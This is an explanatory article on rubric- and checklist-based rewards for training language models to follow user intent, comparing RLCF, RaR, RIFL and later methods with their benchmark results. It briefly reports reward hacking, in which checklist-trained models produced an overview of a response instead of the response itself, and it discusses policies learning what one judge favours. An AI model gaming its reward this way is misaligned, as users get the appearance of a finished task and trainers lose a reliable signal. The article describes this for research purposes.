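# Request-specific rubrics and checklists as rewards for following user intent

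## What a request-specific rubric reward is

A request-specific rubric reward is a score used to train a language model, based on a list of criteria specific to one request. A second language model checks which criteria a response meets, and a formula combines the results into one number. Training then makes high-scoring responses more likely. Researchers use these rewards mainly for requests whose answers a program can't verify, such as medical advice, explanations and long-form writing.

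### Where rewards come from

In reinforcement learning, the model being trained, called the policy, produces a response to a request. Some procedure assigns the response a number, called the reward, and an algorithm adjusts the policy so that responses with high rewards become more probable. Trainers convey what they want only through the reward, so the result depends heavily on how they compute it.

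The most dependable rewards come from programs that check a mathematical answer against the known result or run code against tests. cameronrwolfe's *Rubric-Based Rewards for RL* credits much of the recent progress in reasoning models to these "verifiable" rewards, because a fixed rule is harder to exploit than a learned scorer. But a fixed rule only works when the outcome can be checked automatically, which excludes tasks such as writing a letter of condolence.

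For open-ended requests, developers have usually used learned reward models. In this method, called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare two responses to the same request and pick the better one. A model is trained on many such choices to predict them, and its prediction serves as the reward. *Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) points to two weaknesses: the method needs large volumes of comparisons, and the reward models tend to rely on superficial features such as length, formatting quirks and annotators' biases. The comparisons also don't record why an annotator preferred a response, such as for its accuracy, tone or brevity.

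A general-purpose language model can also grade responses directly when prompted with instructions, in which case it is called a judge. It can compare two responses, score a single response, or measure a response against a reference answer, and it needs no preference data of its own. According to cameronrwolfe, judges may favour longer responses, responses in a certain position in the prompt, and their own responses, and they grade poorly on problems they cannot solve. A rubric specifies which aspects of quality to consider before grading starts. A judge told only to rate a response from 1 to 10 has to choose those aspects each time, a problem that *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* (2025) raises with this kind of grading.

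Two training methods recur in work on rubrics. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) samples several responses to one request from the policy, scores each, and subtracts the group's average from each score. Responses that score above the average become more likely and those below it less likely, while a penalty discourages the policy from moving far from a reference model. DeepSeek's technical report *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) gives the mathematics. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains on pairs of responses to the same request, raising the probability of the preferred response relative to the rejected one. DPO uses a rubric score only to decide which response in a pair is preferred.

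### Criteria, weights and a small example

Suppose someone, the requester, types "Explain blockchain to my grandparents." A criterion is one checkable statement or yes/no question about a response, such as "the response correctly explains what a blockchain is". A rubric is the set of criteria for one request. Each criterion may have a weight, a number that expresses how much it counts. A model called the rubric generator writes the rubric, and the judge's decision on one criterion for one response is called a verdict.

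A checklist is a rubric whose criteria are all yes/no questions. *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* adds the condition that a response is acceptable if and only if the answer to every question is yes. This can hold only if the list covers everything that matters in the request, because an unacceptable response can pass if a requirement is missing.

*From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (2026) gives a compact form of the calculation. For a request $x$ and a response $y$, the judge returns a verdict $z_k$ on each of $K$ criteria, with $z_k = 1$ for a criterion that the response meets and $0$ otherwise. With weights $w_k$, the rubric reward is

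$$r(x,y) = \frac{\sum_{k=1}^{K} w_k z_k}{\sum_{k=1}^{K} \max(w_k, 0)}$$

A criterion that describes a fault can have a negative weight, so a response with that fault loses points. Because the denominator includes only positive weights, a response that meets every positively weighted criterion and has none of the faults scores 1.

A request to explain blockchain to grandparents might have three criteria: the explanation is correct (weight 5), it avoids technical terms or explains them in everyday words (weight 3), and it compares the blockchain with something from daily life (weight 2). Under GRPO, a group of four responses to this request might have an average reward of 0.7.

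| Response | Correct | Plain words | Everyday comparison | Reward | Reward minus average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Textbook definition full of "hashes" and "consensus" | yes | no | no | 0.5 | −0.2 |
| Plain account without a comparison | yes | yes | no | 0.8 | +0.1 |
| Village notebook of which every household keeps a copy | yes | yes | yes | 1.0 | +0.3 |
| Friendly comparison with a bank vault that gets the idea wrong | no | yes | yes | 0.5 | −0.2 |

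Training on this group would push the policy towards the village notebook and away from both the textbook and the vault.

Gunjal and colleagues point out that a program-checked reward fits the same formula, with a single criterion of weight 1 and a program that compares the answer with the known result. Other designs allow more than two outcomes per criterion. In *DR Tulu* (2025), which studies models that search for sources and write cited answers, the judge can award 0, 0.5 or 1. *SPRI* (2025) includes a rubric, written by the model Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, for judging a non-technical explanation of blockchain. The rubric asks one broad question and describes five score levels, with lower scores for explanations that still contain jargon.

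### Three things called intent

Writers on the subject often speak of the user's intent as if it were one thing. The grandparents' request contains at least three.

The stated instruction is to explain blockchain. Avoiding jargon is an implied condition, which most readers would infer from the word "grandparents". The requester's own judgment comes later, on reading the response, and draws on everything he or she knows about these two people. That includes what the grandparents already understand, which appears nowhere in the request.

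*From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026) makes a related distinction between criteria that come from explicit constraints in an instruction and criteria for what users expect but never state. A careful reader can often infer both kinds from the text, but the requester's private knowledge is harder to recover. Suppose the grandmother kept a shop's accounts for thirty years. "Ledger" is an ordinary word to her, and a ledger of which every customer holds a copy may be the best explanation she could get. A judge applying the plain-words criterion might still fail that response for jargon. The same verdict would be right if another requester typed the same sentence about grandparents who have never seen a ledger. A rubric generator that sees only the sentence has no basis for treating the two cases differently.

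An independent human rater can check the stated instruction and can usually infer the implied conditions, but has to guess at whatever else the user wanted. Agreement between a judge and such a rater is therefore good evidence that the judge has read the request sensibly, but much weaker evidence that the user would be satisfied.

### What each link can lose

The procedure forms a chain: requester, request, rubric, verdicts, reward, policy. At every link something of what the requester wanted can drop out.

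People write short requests and leave out context that seems obvious to them, such as the grandmother's thirty years of bookkeeping. Better grading cannot recover that context, though a longer request or a question back to the requester might.

When the generator turns a request into a rubric, it can omit a requirement or add one that nobody had in mind. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) notes that either error can make the final reward misleading, even when the judge's feedback is fluent. Omissions often concern implied conditions. *RubricBench* (2026), which compares generated rubrics with human ones, found that models under standard prompting struggle to work out the unstated rules that human experts prioritize. The rubric in *SPRI* shows how an added requirement could do harm. It requires plain language, but it also requires coverage of blockchain's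 "diverse applications" and penalizes responses that leave out key ones. If a trainer applied that rubric to the grandparents' request, a response that explained the basic idea clearly and then stopped could lose marks for omitting something the requester never mentioned.

A judge has to interpret the words in a rubric before it can give verdicts. "Avoids jargon" has no sharp boundary, and "helpful" is even vaguer. Shan and Shao (2026), in *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, attribute much of the difficulty to this vagueness. Broad terms depend on user context that the judge does not have, and criteria tend to specify what to evaluate but not how. They also argue that the effective meaning of a criterion can drift during training even though its wording stays the same. For example, "factual accuracy" separates responses well when half of them contain gross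 errors, but functions differently once nearly all are correct. They base the idea of drift on a synthesis of the literature, and their proposed measure of it has not yet been validated empirically.

The reward combines the verdicts on several criteria into one number. In the table, the textbook definition, which is true but unreadable, scores 0.5, and so does the mistaken vault comparison, which is readable but false. GRPO therefore discourages both equally. Whether that tie is right depends on the criteria's weights, which the requester did not choose.

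The policy learns whatever raises its score, and reward hacking occurs when that differs from what the reward was meant to measure. *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* reports an early case, in which models trained to complete checklists sometimes produced a high-level overview of a response instead of the response itself. The researchers then added the same requirement to every checklist, that the response address the request directly, contain no excessive or off-topic material, and match the context.

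Errors accumulate from step to step, and accuracy at a later step does not make up for errors at an earlier one. For example, even a perfect judge will not assess a criterion that the rubric lacks.

### Origins

The idea is hard to credit to any single paper. According to cameronrwolfe, prompts for model judges gradually became more detailed until they amounted to rubrics. An important predecessor was Constitutional AI, which Anthropic published in 2022. It used a list of natural-language principles, the "constitution", to guide a model's feedback on responses, and the list was the same for every request. Shan and Shao compare a constitution to a prior in probability, the criteria one would hold before seeing any request, and a request-specific rubric to what those criteria become once the request is known. They present this as a way of organising the field, since most systems do not calculate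 rubrics this way.

Request-specific rubric rewards combine two techniques that were still separate in 2024. Researchers were using per-request checklists for evaluation. TICK, for example, turned an instruction into yes/no questions for grading responses. Rule Based Rewards showed that natural-language rules could supply a training reward directly, but its rules covered safety rather than the particulars of each request. In HealthBench, a 2025 benchmark, physicians wrote a separate rubric for each medical conversation, again for evaluation.

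Two papers from July 2025 used scores from request-specific criteria to train models. Gunjal and colleagues introduced Rubrics as Rewards (RaR), which uses rubric scores on medical and scientific questions as rewards in GRPO. *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* introduced Reinforcement Learning from Checklist Feedback (RLCF), which uses checklist scores on everyday requests to choose the preferred and rejected responses for DPO.

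### Use by model developers

Developers' technical reports contain some evidence that this method has been used to train released models. According to *DeepSeek-V3.2*, a generative reward model (a language model acting as judge) scored responses to general tasks, and each prompt had "its own rubrics for evaluation". Reasoning and agent tasks in the same run used rule-based rewards. For the successor model, according to *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), DeepSeek stopped using conventional reward models for hard-to-verify tasks. It prepared "rubric-guided" training data and had the model being trained act as the judge, using reinforcement learning to improve both its judging and its answers. That description could fit rubrics shared across many requests as well as rubrics for single ones. Shan and Shao also name GLM-5 and Qwen3 among the production systems whose reports mention rubric-like criteria. The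 criteria they list for GLM-5's chat and role-play data are general dimensions, such as creativity, coherence and consistency over long dialogues, which are closer to a shared standard than to a rubric for each request. They caution that developers often document these practices only in part.

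## Three complete procedures from request to trained model

Three systems from 2025 cover every step from request to trained policy, and each gives its rubric generator a different source of information about what the requester wanted. RLCF, the checklist method, uses the text of the request. RaR, which covers medical and scientific questions, adds a reference answer, an existing response that the developers treat as good. Rubric-based Instruction-Following Learning (RIFL), from Meta, trains its generator on criteria written by the people who wrote the requests.

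The published results test only parts of the idea that the trained model improves as the source of the criteria moves closer to the requester, because each team chose its own starting model, benchmarks and baselines.

### RLCF: a checklist from the request

RLCF begins with WildChat, a collection of conversations between real users and chatbots. The researchers discarded conversations that were toxic, not in English or longer than two turns, and generated checklists for 130,000 requests. The users who wrote these requests took no further part in the procedure, so nobody asked them whether a checklist matched what they had in mind.

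*Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* compares two ways to write the checklist. The direct method prompts a model to turn the request into yes/no questions. For "Explain blockchain to my grandparents", the questions might be "Does the response explain blockchain?" and "Is it suitable for grandparents?" Both questions are fair, but they mostly repeat the request, and the judge still has to work out what would suit grandparents.

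The candidate-based method counts anything in the request as a requirement if a response would fail without it. Four models from the Qwen2.5 family, with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters, first answer each request, producing responses of varying quality. The much larger Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct is then given these responses and asked to list all the ways they could fail. It also gives each item an importance weight from 0 to 100. A very small model might answer the grandparents' request with a paragraph about hashes, and the vague question about suitability could then become a concrete one about unexplained technical terms.

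The weak responses contain no extra information from the requester, so they would not reveal the grandmother's years of bookkeeping. They give the generator examples of common failures, but it still has to infer from the request which differences matter.

One resulting checklist is for a question about how dyspraxia, a coordination disorder, affects incident command in the fire service. The first item checks whether the response explains this effect (weight 100). The others check whether it flows logically (90), gives more than one way in which dyspraxia matters (80), leaves out irrelevant information (75) and is concise (75). Only the first item restates the question. Requiring several effects is a guess at what the requester wants, and it would count against a response that thoroughly explained only the most serious one, even if that was all the requester needed.

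The researchers compared the two methods by having GPT-4o grade checklists for all 500 requests in InFoBench, a benchmark that breaks requests into separate requirements. They also graded checklists for 50 of the easier requests by hand.

| Quality of the checklist | Direct, graded by hand | Candidate-based, graded by hand | Direct, graded by GPT-4o | Candidate-based, graded by GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
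| Judged the better list overall (%) | 38.0 | 56.0 | 40.6 | 51.2 |
| Natural: follows from the request | 94.9 | 93.9 | 88.0 | 85.1 |
| Objective: easy to verify | 88.5 | 91.9 | 88.9 | 89.7 |
| Comprehensive: covers most of what matters | 74.0 | 82.0 | 69.2 | 64.8 |
| Atomic: one aspect per question | 68.0 | 90.0 | 98.6 | 99.0 |

The candidate-based lists scored higher overall in both evaluations. The researchers describe the two evaluations as consistent in direction, but the results for comprehensiveness point in opposite directions. The candidate-based lists are eight points ahead in the hand grades and more than four points behind in GPT-4o's. Of the four qualities, comprehensiveness is the closest to a measure of whether the list covers what the requester wanted, so the evidence on that point is mixed. Both evaluations also found the candidate-based lists slightly less natural, as might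 be expected of criteria that start from faults in responses. Their more consistent advantage is that their items are easier to check. The researchers had reason to want this, since earlier work suggested that wrongly rewarding a bad response often does more harm in reinforcement learning than wrongly rejecting a good one.

### From checklists to preference pairs

The policy, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, writes two responses to each request. The judge, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, scores each response on each checklist item from 0 to 100, averaging 25 samples to reduce noise. If a program can check an item exactly, such as how often a letter appears, the system averages the judge's score with the program's result. The response's total score is a weighted average of its item scores.

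Many pairs contain two responses of similar quality, and the policy would learn little from them. The researchers therefore kept only the 40% of pairs with the largest difference on at least one checklist item. In each remaining pair, the response with the higher total score became the preferred one for DPO.

Because the filter is applied to individual items, a pair can pass it even if the overall scores are almost equal. Suppose one response to the grandparents' request scores 90 for accuracy and 20 for plain language, and the other scores 20 and 91. With equal weights, the second response's average is half a point higher. DPO would then treat it as the preferred response, although the checklist gives almost no reason to choose between them.

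DPO training took about three hours on eight H100 processors. Grading the responses took roughly four days on the same kind of machine, so the judge uses most of RLCF's compute.

The kind of checklist also affected the trained model. On FollowBench, which tests requests with increasing numbers of constraints, the share of responses that satisfied every constraint rose from 71.4% before training to 72.8% with direct checklists and 75.3% with candidate-based ones. On IFEval, which tests format rules that a script can check, the average fell from 77.3 to 76.9 with direct checklists but rose to 78.6 with candidate-based ones. On InFoBench, the two kinds performed nearly the same, raising the score from 78.1 to 84.3 with direct checklists and 84.1 with candidate-based ones.

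*Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* offers two possible explanations for the advantage of the candidate-based lists. The lists may be more detailed and objective. Or a policy already trained to follow instructions may gain little from a list that repeats the request, and more from a list of failures it might not already avoid. The experiment doesn't distinguish between these explanations.

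### Checklists against reward models

The researchers ran the same DPO procedure with other ways of choosing the preferred response. Two baselines used learned reward models, Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B and ArmoRM-Llama3-8B. In a third, the same 72-billion-parameter judge rated whole responses from 0 to 100 without a checklist. Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval, the last two benchmarks in the table, compare whole responses to requests like those of ordinary users.

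| What chose the preferred response | IFEval | InFoBench | FollowBench (all constraints met) | Arena-Hard | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (model before training) | 77.3 | 78.1 | 71.4 | 51.3 | 33.5 |
| Skywork reward model | 76.0 | 82.0 | 69.5 | 55.1 | 44.8 |
| ArmoRM reward model | 76.0 | 83.5 | 70.4 | 50.8 | 37.6 |
| Judge without a checklist | 75.2 | 76.1 | 70.3 | 51.0 | 28.8 |
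| Judge with a checklist (RLCF) | 78.6 | 84.1 | 75.3 | 54.6 | 36.2 |

RLCF was the only method that improved the model on all five benchmarks, but the paper's title overstates the results. Skywork beat RLCF on AlpacaEval by 8.6 points, and by 4.4 after a correction for response length. ArmoRM also beat RLCF on AlpacaEval, and Skywork led narrowly on Arena-Hard.

The checklists did best on benchmarks that count satisfied requirements, which is also what a checklist reward measures. Skywork did best on benchmarks that compare whole responses, and reward models learn from such comparisons. Which result matters more depends on how you think people judge responses. FollowBench is more relevant to users who need every instruction in a long request followed, while AlpacaEval may better reflect users who ask a casual question and judge the answer by its general quality.

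The comparison with the plain judge is the most informative because both methods use the same large model and a nearly identical prompt. Training on the judge's ratings without a checklist lowered the model's score on all five benchmarks, so the gain from RLCF can't come merely from having a bigger model do the grading. In one example, a request to translate "Hello how are you doing?" into Spanish, the plain judge gave 100 points both to a correct translation and to a garbled string in several languages. When asked the checklist's two questions, about language and accuracy, the same judge gave the correct translation 95.2 and the garbled string 0.

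RLCF also helped the model avoid answering the main question while ignoring a qualifier. FollowBench has a category for such "content" constraints. One example asks how economic data might affect an interest-rate decision and adds that the answer should consider inflation. In this category, RLCF raised the share of fully satisfactory responses from 60.0% to 66.4%, while training with Skywork reduced it to 52.8%. The researchers suggest that checklists lead the model to attend to the whole instruction.

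RLCF worked less well on a model without prior instruction training. The base version of Qwen2.5-7B scored 51.7% on FollowBench after RLCF, compared with 55.8% after ordinary supervised training on WildChat conversations.

### RaR: criteria from a reference answer

RLCF's generator must infer from the request what a good response contains, which is harder when the request calls for expert knowledge. Gunjal and colleagues therefore gave their generator a reference answer along with each question. They collected about 20,000 medical questions and 20,000 science questions from existing datasets. OpenAI's GPT-4o wrote the medical rubrics, and o3-mini wrote the science ones.

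The prompt specifies 7 to 20 criteria per question, each clear enough for a non-expert to apply without looking anything up. The resulting rubrics averaged 7.5 criteria. The generator gives each criterion one of four importance labels. "Essential" marks facts or safety checks without which the response is invalid, "Important" marks reasoning or completeness that strongly affects quality, "Optional" marks helpful style or extra depth, and "Pitfall" marks mistakes that people often make on that question.

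One medical question is how much sodium bicarbonate to give in the first four hours to a 65-kilogram patient with severe metabolic acidosis, a dangerous excess of acid in the blood. The reference answer multiplies the patient's base deficit of 40 by the weight and by 0.3 to get 780 milliequivalents, but recommends only about 150 at first because a rapid full correction has its own risks. The rubric's two essential criteria are the formula and the recommendation of about 150. Without the reference answer, a rubric generator could easily have stopped at 780 and required the wrong dose.

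The reference answer thus gives the generator the content of a correct response but little information about the person asking. The same rubric labels a step-by-step calculation "Important", which would suit a student preparing for an exam better than a doctor who needs a dose. Errors in the reference can also pass into the rubric, and Gunjal and colleagues acknowledge that the rubric's quality depends on the reference's.

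Some references give the generator very little information. For a chemistry question about the solubility of boric acid, the whole reference is one sentence saying that the acid dissolves better in ethanol than in benzene. The rubric nevertheless has seven criteria. One of them, labeled "Important", requires an explanation of how "immulcifiers" affect solubility. The generator copied this word from the question without correcting it, though it is presumably a misspelling of "emulsifiers".

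During training, the policy (Qwen2.5-7B) writes 16 responses to each question, GPT-4o-mini scores them with the rubric, and GRPO updates the policy. In the most successful version, GPT-4o-mini reads the full rubric and gives each response one rating from 1 to 10. RLCF collected its pairs once, before training, whereas RaR scores new responses from the current policy at every step, so its rubrics must work for whatever the policy learns to write during training.

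### What the reference answer adds

Gunjal and colleagues tested the medical model on HealthBench's 5,000 conversations. It scored up to 31% higher than a model trained on 1-to-10 ratings from a judge that had no rubric. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions, the gain was up to 7%. Both gains are relative to the baseline's score, not percentage points. In their first release, in July 2025, they reported a gain of up to 28% on 1,000 of the HealthBench conversations.

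RaR's advantage was smaller, though consistent, over a stronger baseline in which the judge compared each response with the reference answer but had no rubric. The HealthBench gain may also be inflated. GPT-4o-mini gave both the training rewards and the final HealthBench scores, so the policy may have learned to produce responses that this judge in particular scores highly. The gain was much smaller on GPQA-Diamond, which mostly avoids this problem because its questions have known answers.

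The researchers also tried one generic rubric for all questions. Its four criteria were whether a response was factually correct, complete, concise and useful for the user's practical needs. This version underperformed, so telling the judge to consider the user's needs apparently did little to help it identify them. According to Gunjal and colleagues, generic criteria miss what a particular question requires and the mistakes people typically make on it.

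In another experiment, the researchers varied the source of the criteria. They trained on about 3,500 HealthBench conversations and tested on 1,000 others.

| What the policy learned from | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Expert answers, by imitation | 20.4% |
| Judge's rating without a rubric | 23.9% |
| Judge's rating against a reference answer | 31.7% |
| Generated rubric, no reference answer | 32.0% |
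| Generated rubric, with a reference answer | 35.9% |
| Human-written rubric | 34.8% |

A rubric generated from the conversation alone added 8.1 points to the plain rating. This step used no new human information, so the gain presumably came from having the generator spell out beforehand what the judge should look for. The reference answer added another 3.9 points. Gunjal and colleagues write that even their weakest rubric method significantly surpassed ratings against a reference, but the difference in the table is 0.3 points.

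Human-written rubrics scored 1.1 points below the best generated ones. The table has no margins of error, and the researchers call the two comparable, which seems right. Even a tie is somewhat surprising, because HealthBench's physicians wrote the rubrics for both the training conversations and the test, so one would expect the human-written rubrics to have an advantage.

The physicians wrote as medical experts, and the test measured whether responses met expert standards, not whether the people asking got what they wanted. It therefore does not show that generated criteria capture a requester's intent as well as people can.

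How much a reference answer helps also depends on the generator. In a similar comparison, rubrics from o3-mini led to a score of 32.4% without references and 35.9% with them. Without references, rubrics from GPT-4o led to 34.2%, and those from the small Qwen-7B-Instruct led to 31.9%. A reference may therefore help stronger generators less, at least where the missing information is medical knowledge they already have. All the generators in this experiment are old, and the benefit of references could be smaller with current ones.

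*RAR^2* (2026) later refined the rubrics by keeping only criteria that get stable verdicts from the judge and distinguish between responses in the same group. In training two newer Qwen3 models, this improved on RaR by an average of 3.09% for one and 3.66% for the other, which suggests that some criteria in an ordinary RaR rubric add more noise than guidance.

### AdvancedIF: one person writes the request and the rubric

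In both RLCF and RaR, a fixed model writes the rubric from a prompt and another applies it. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Alternating Reinforcement Learning for Rubric-Based Reward Modeling in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, object that neither model learns the preferences it is supposed to represent. Their system, Rubric-ARM, trains the rubric generator and the judge in turns, using data on which of two responses was preferred. A rubric counts as good if it leads the judge to pick the preferred response.

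Meta's researchers trained both parts too, but they started from written criteria. *AdvancedIF* (He, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes a benchmark of the same name and a training procedure called RIFL. For the benchmark, annotators from Surge AI wrote 1,645 conversations. The person who wrote a request also wrote its rubric, with up to 20 criteria, and other people reviewed it in several rounds. The researchers did this to minimise mismatches between what the user intended and what the rubric checks.

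AdvancedIF has three parts. The first contains 402 single requests, each with at least six instructions about things like tone, format, length or what to leave out. The second contains 736 conversations, averaging nearly eight turns, that test whether a model follows instructions from earlier turns. The third contains 507 conversations that test whether a model follows a system prompt, the standing instructions a developer gives it before the user types anything. These have the longest rubrics, averaging almost ten criteria.

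One rubric for a request for hikes in the Ozarks checks whether the response lists five to eight hikes, orders them from shortest to longest, and replaces two trails suggested in an earlier turn. The user stated all of these requirements, but others require some inference. Surge AI (2025) gives the example of a pregnant traveller planning a weekend in Florida, who first says she doesn't want to stay out past eight and later explains that she wants to be back at the hotel by then. She had mentioned that the hotel is 40 minutes from downtown, so a good plan has her leave by 7:20, even though she never stated that time.

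o3-mini judges each response and gives credit only if the response meets every criterion. The annotators kept only requests on which a model had failed, so the benchmark is deliberately hard.

AdvancedIF's design discouraged annotators from adding criteria based on knowledge only they had, although this arrangement allows it in principle. They had to avoid requests with ambiguous intentions and derive the criteria from the instructions. They were also writing test material rather than asking for something they needed. A request to explain blockchain to someone's grandparents, with a hidden criterion that "ledger" is a familiar word, would hardly fit. AdvancedIF therefore tests instructions that a careful reader could find in the conversation, and provides little evidence about those that exist only in the requester's head.

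### RIFL: learning to write such criteria

Annotators can't write a rubric for every training request, so RIFL trains a model to do it. The researchers collected several thousand human-written rubrics for a separate set of requests and fine-tuned Meta's Llama 4 Maverick to write similar ones. Fine-tuning brought the model's criteria closer to the annotators'. The researchers trained a second copy of Maverick as the judge, using people's verdicts on individual criteria.

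A third copy served as the policy. The training requests again came from human writers, but the trained generator wrote the rubrics. The policy received a reward of 1 if the judge found that its response met every criterion, and 0 otherwise. Each rubric also included two standard criteria against self-praise and unfinished responses.

Surge AI, whose annotators wrote the human rubrics, says that Meta used them as reward signals. According to He and colleagues, those rubrics trained the generator, and the policy's rewards came from rubrics the generator wrote. The human contribution to the rewards was therefore indirect. The generator could learn what kinds of things people list when they spell out a request, such as a limit from an earlier turn that still applies, but not what the author of a particular training request had in mind beyond the text.

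Training raised the policy's average on AdvancedIF from 51.4% to 58.1%. Scores rose in all three parts of the benchmark, from 60.7% to 66.4% on complex single requests, from 51.0% to 56.4% on instructions from earlier turns, and from 42.4% to 51.5% on system prompts. On MultiChallenge, a benchmark of long conversations, the score rose from 37.4% to 40.3%. The IFEval score barely changed, from 89.9% to 90.0%.

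The smaller gain on MultiChallenge is probably a better guide to how well the training generalises. The same company annotated AdvancedIF and the training data, and both contain the same type of request. He and colleagues included the other two benchmarks partly to test performance outside that distribution. The AdvancedIF result does have some support, because o3-mini graded the test and a different, trained judge supplied the rewards, so the policy could not raise its test score merely by exploiting the trained judge's quirks.

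It is harder to tell how much of the improvement came from the human-written criteria. The main comparison includes only Maverick before and after RIFL. It doesn't include a policy trained with rubrics from an untrained generator, or one trained with an ordinary reward model. The 6.7-point rise might therefore have come largely from the trained judge or the strict reward. RaR's experiment with reference answers is more useful here because it changes the source of the criteria and compares the resulting policies.

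### Reading the old scores

The absolute scores of all three systems are out of date. RLCF and RaR trained Qwen2.5 models with 7 billion parameters, and even RIFL's much larger Maverick was well behind the leading models of late 2025. In the first AdvancedIF results, GPT-5 averaged 77.9% and Gemini 3 Pro 74.7%, and newer models have since replaced both.

Later scores on the same benchmark may also use a different measure. In June 2026, Microsoft AI (2026) reported AdvancedIF scores of 85 for its model MAI-Thinking-1 and 86 for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6. Those scores are the share of individual criteria met, whereas RIFL's 58.1% is the share of responses that met all their criteria, so the two can't be compared directly. A response with an independent 86% chance of meeting each of eight criteria would meet all eight only about 30% of the time. The actual share would be higher because real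 failures tend to occur together.

The differences within each study are probably more reliable than the scores themselves. They support using specific criteria over a generic rubric or an unguided rating, and they suggest that information beyond the request can improve the criteria further. The evidence for the second point comes mainly from RaR, where the extra information was about medicine rather than the requester. None of the three studies had people with needs of their own judge whether the trained model's responses met those needs.

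| | RLCF | RaR | RIFL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of information about intent | Text of the request, with weak responses to reveal possible failures | Request and a reference answer | Rubrics by people who wrote the requests, used to train the generator |
| Rubric generator | Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, prompted | GPT-4o for medicine, o3-mini for science, both prompted | Llama 4 Maverick, fine-tuned |
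| Judge | Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, with programs for exact checks | GPT-4o-mini | Llama 4 Maverick, trained on human verdicts |
| Policy | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama 4 Maverick |
| Training method | DPO on the 40% of pairs that differ most on a single item | GRPO with 16 responses per question | Reinforcement learning with a reward only for meeting all criteria |
| Main result | Gains on all five benchmarks; behind both reward models on AlpacaEval | Up to 31% above rubric-free ratings on HealthBench and 7% on GPQA-Diamond, in relative terms | From 51.4% to 58.1% on AdvancedIF |

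## Choosing how to write the rubric

Methods that came after RLCF, RaR and RIFL supplement the request with other material, and several keep revising the rubric after the first draft. A developer with thousands of requests has to choose among these methods, usually without being able to ask the requesters what they meant.

Shan and Shao distinguish a rubric's coverage (how many relevant aspects of quality it captures) from its discriminative power (how far apart it scores good and bad responses). Developers can estimate discriminative power by scoring just a few sample responses, and most newer methods focus on it. But a criterion can separate responses without mattering to the requester. For example, half of all explanations of blockchain might mention Bitcoin, but the grandparents might not care whether theirs does.

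### Borrowing from similar requests

Some developers already have human-written rubrics for other requests. *RubricRAG* (Dhole and Agichtein, 2026) uses such rubrics as examples. For each new health question, it finds the 20 most similar questions in a part of HealthBench set aside for this purpose. It gives these questions and their physician-written rubrics to Qwen3-14B, which writes criteria for the new question.

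A small model compares the result with the physicians' own rubric for that question by rating how closely each criterion in one rubric matches its nearest counterpart in the other. On a scale from 0 to 1, similarity averaged 0.521 when the generator had no examples, 0.548 with random examples and 0.567 with retrieved ones. More than half of this modest gain came from showing the generator any physicians' rubrics, even randomly chosen ones. Compared with no examples, retrieval reduced the share of physicians' criteria without a close match from 56% to 41%, but it also made the generator repeat itself more.

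Dhole and Agichtein also scored one physician-written response to each of 300 questions with both the generated rubric and the physicians' rubric. The rank correlation between the two sets of scores was highest for RubricRAG (0.545) and lowest for a generator they had trained with GRPO, partly to imitate the physicians (0.331). A generator without examples reached 0.426.

These correlations are only weak evidence about training, because they compare responses to different questions, whereas GRPO compares responses to the same question. A rubric could do reasonably well at comparing responses across questions but badly at comparing responses to the same one.

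In one HealthBench question, someone in labour at a small rural health post with no surgery unit asks what to do if there are complications. Without examples, the generator wrote sensible but generic criteria, such as listing the signs that call for an emergency transfer. Retrieval made the criteria more specific, but some don't fit the question. One gives 7 points for recommending a birth plan, which is late advice for someone already in labour. Another gives 8 points for steps that include monitoring the vital signs of mother and fetus, which is the staff's job. Both criteria might suit a question from someone earlier in pregnancy, or from a midwife. People in different situations can ask similar questions, and this method can't distinguish between those situations.

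Both rubrics also contain a plain mistake. The one written with retrieval deducts 10 points from a response that "avoids recommending unsafe or unproven interventions", so a judge that applies this literally will penalize the safer response. The generator without examples made this kind of mistake several times in one rubric. That may be why its rubrics gave the physicians' responses an average score slightly below zero.

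### Splitting criteria that most responses meet

*Rethinking Rubric Generation for Improving LLM Judge and Reward Modeling* (Shen, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) introduces Recursive Rubric Decomposition (RRD), which needs only sample responses, whereas retrieval requires a library of rubrics. RRD starts with eight responses from two strong models, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and a first list of criteria. If more than two of the eight responses meet a criterion, the generator splits it into narrower ones. For example, it might split "suitable for grandparents" into one criterion about unexplained terms and another about familiar comparisons.

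New criteria then go through two filters. The first removes near-duplicates. The second removes criteria that favour responses from a weak model, Llama3-8B, over those from GPT-4o, on the assumption that the stronger model usually answers better. The cycle stops after 15 rejected proposals. In one test, the average rubric grew from 7.4 criteria to about 20.

More criteria help only if they add independent information. Shen and colleagues derive a bound on the probability that the total score favours the worse of two responses. In the simplest case, with $m$ equally weighted criteria, the bound is

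$$P(\text{wrong}) \le \exp\left(-\frac{m\,\mu^2}{2\sigma^2\,[1+(m-1)\rho]}\right)$$

Here $\mu$ measures how strongly each criterion tends to favour the better response, $\sigma^2$ is the variance of its errors, and $\rho$ is the correlation between the errors of different criteria. If $\rho$ is 0, every extra criterion lowers the bound. If $\rho$ is 0.25, 20 criteria are equivalent to only about 3.5 independent ones, and adding more can never raise that figure above four.

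RRD therefore reduces the weight of criteria whose verdicts are positively correlated. It sets the weights in proportion to $\Sigma^{-1/2}\mathbf{1}$, where $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix of the verdicts and $\mathbf{1}$ is a vector of ones. This needs no human labels, but it doesn't account for which criteria the requester considers important.

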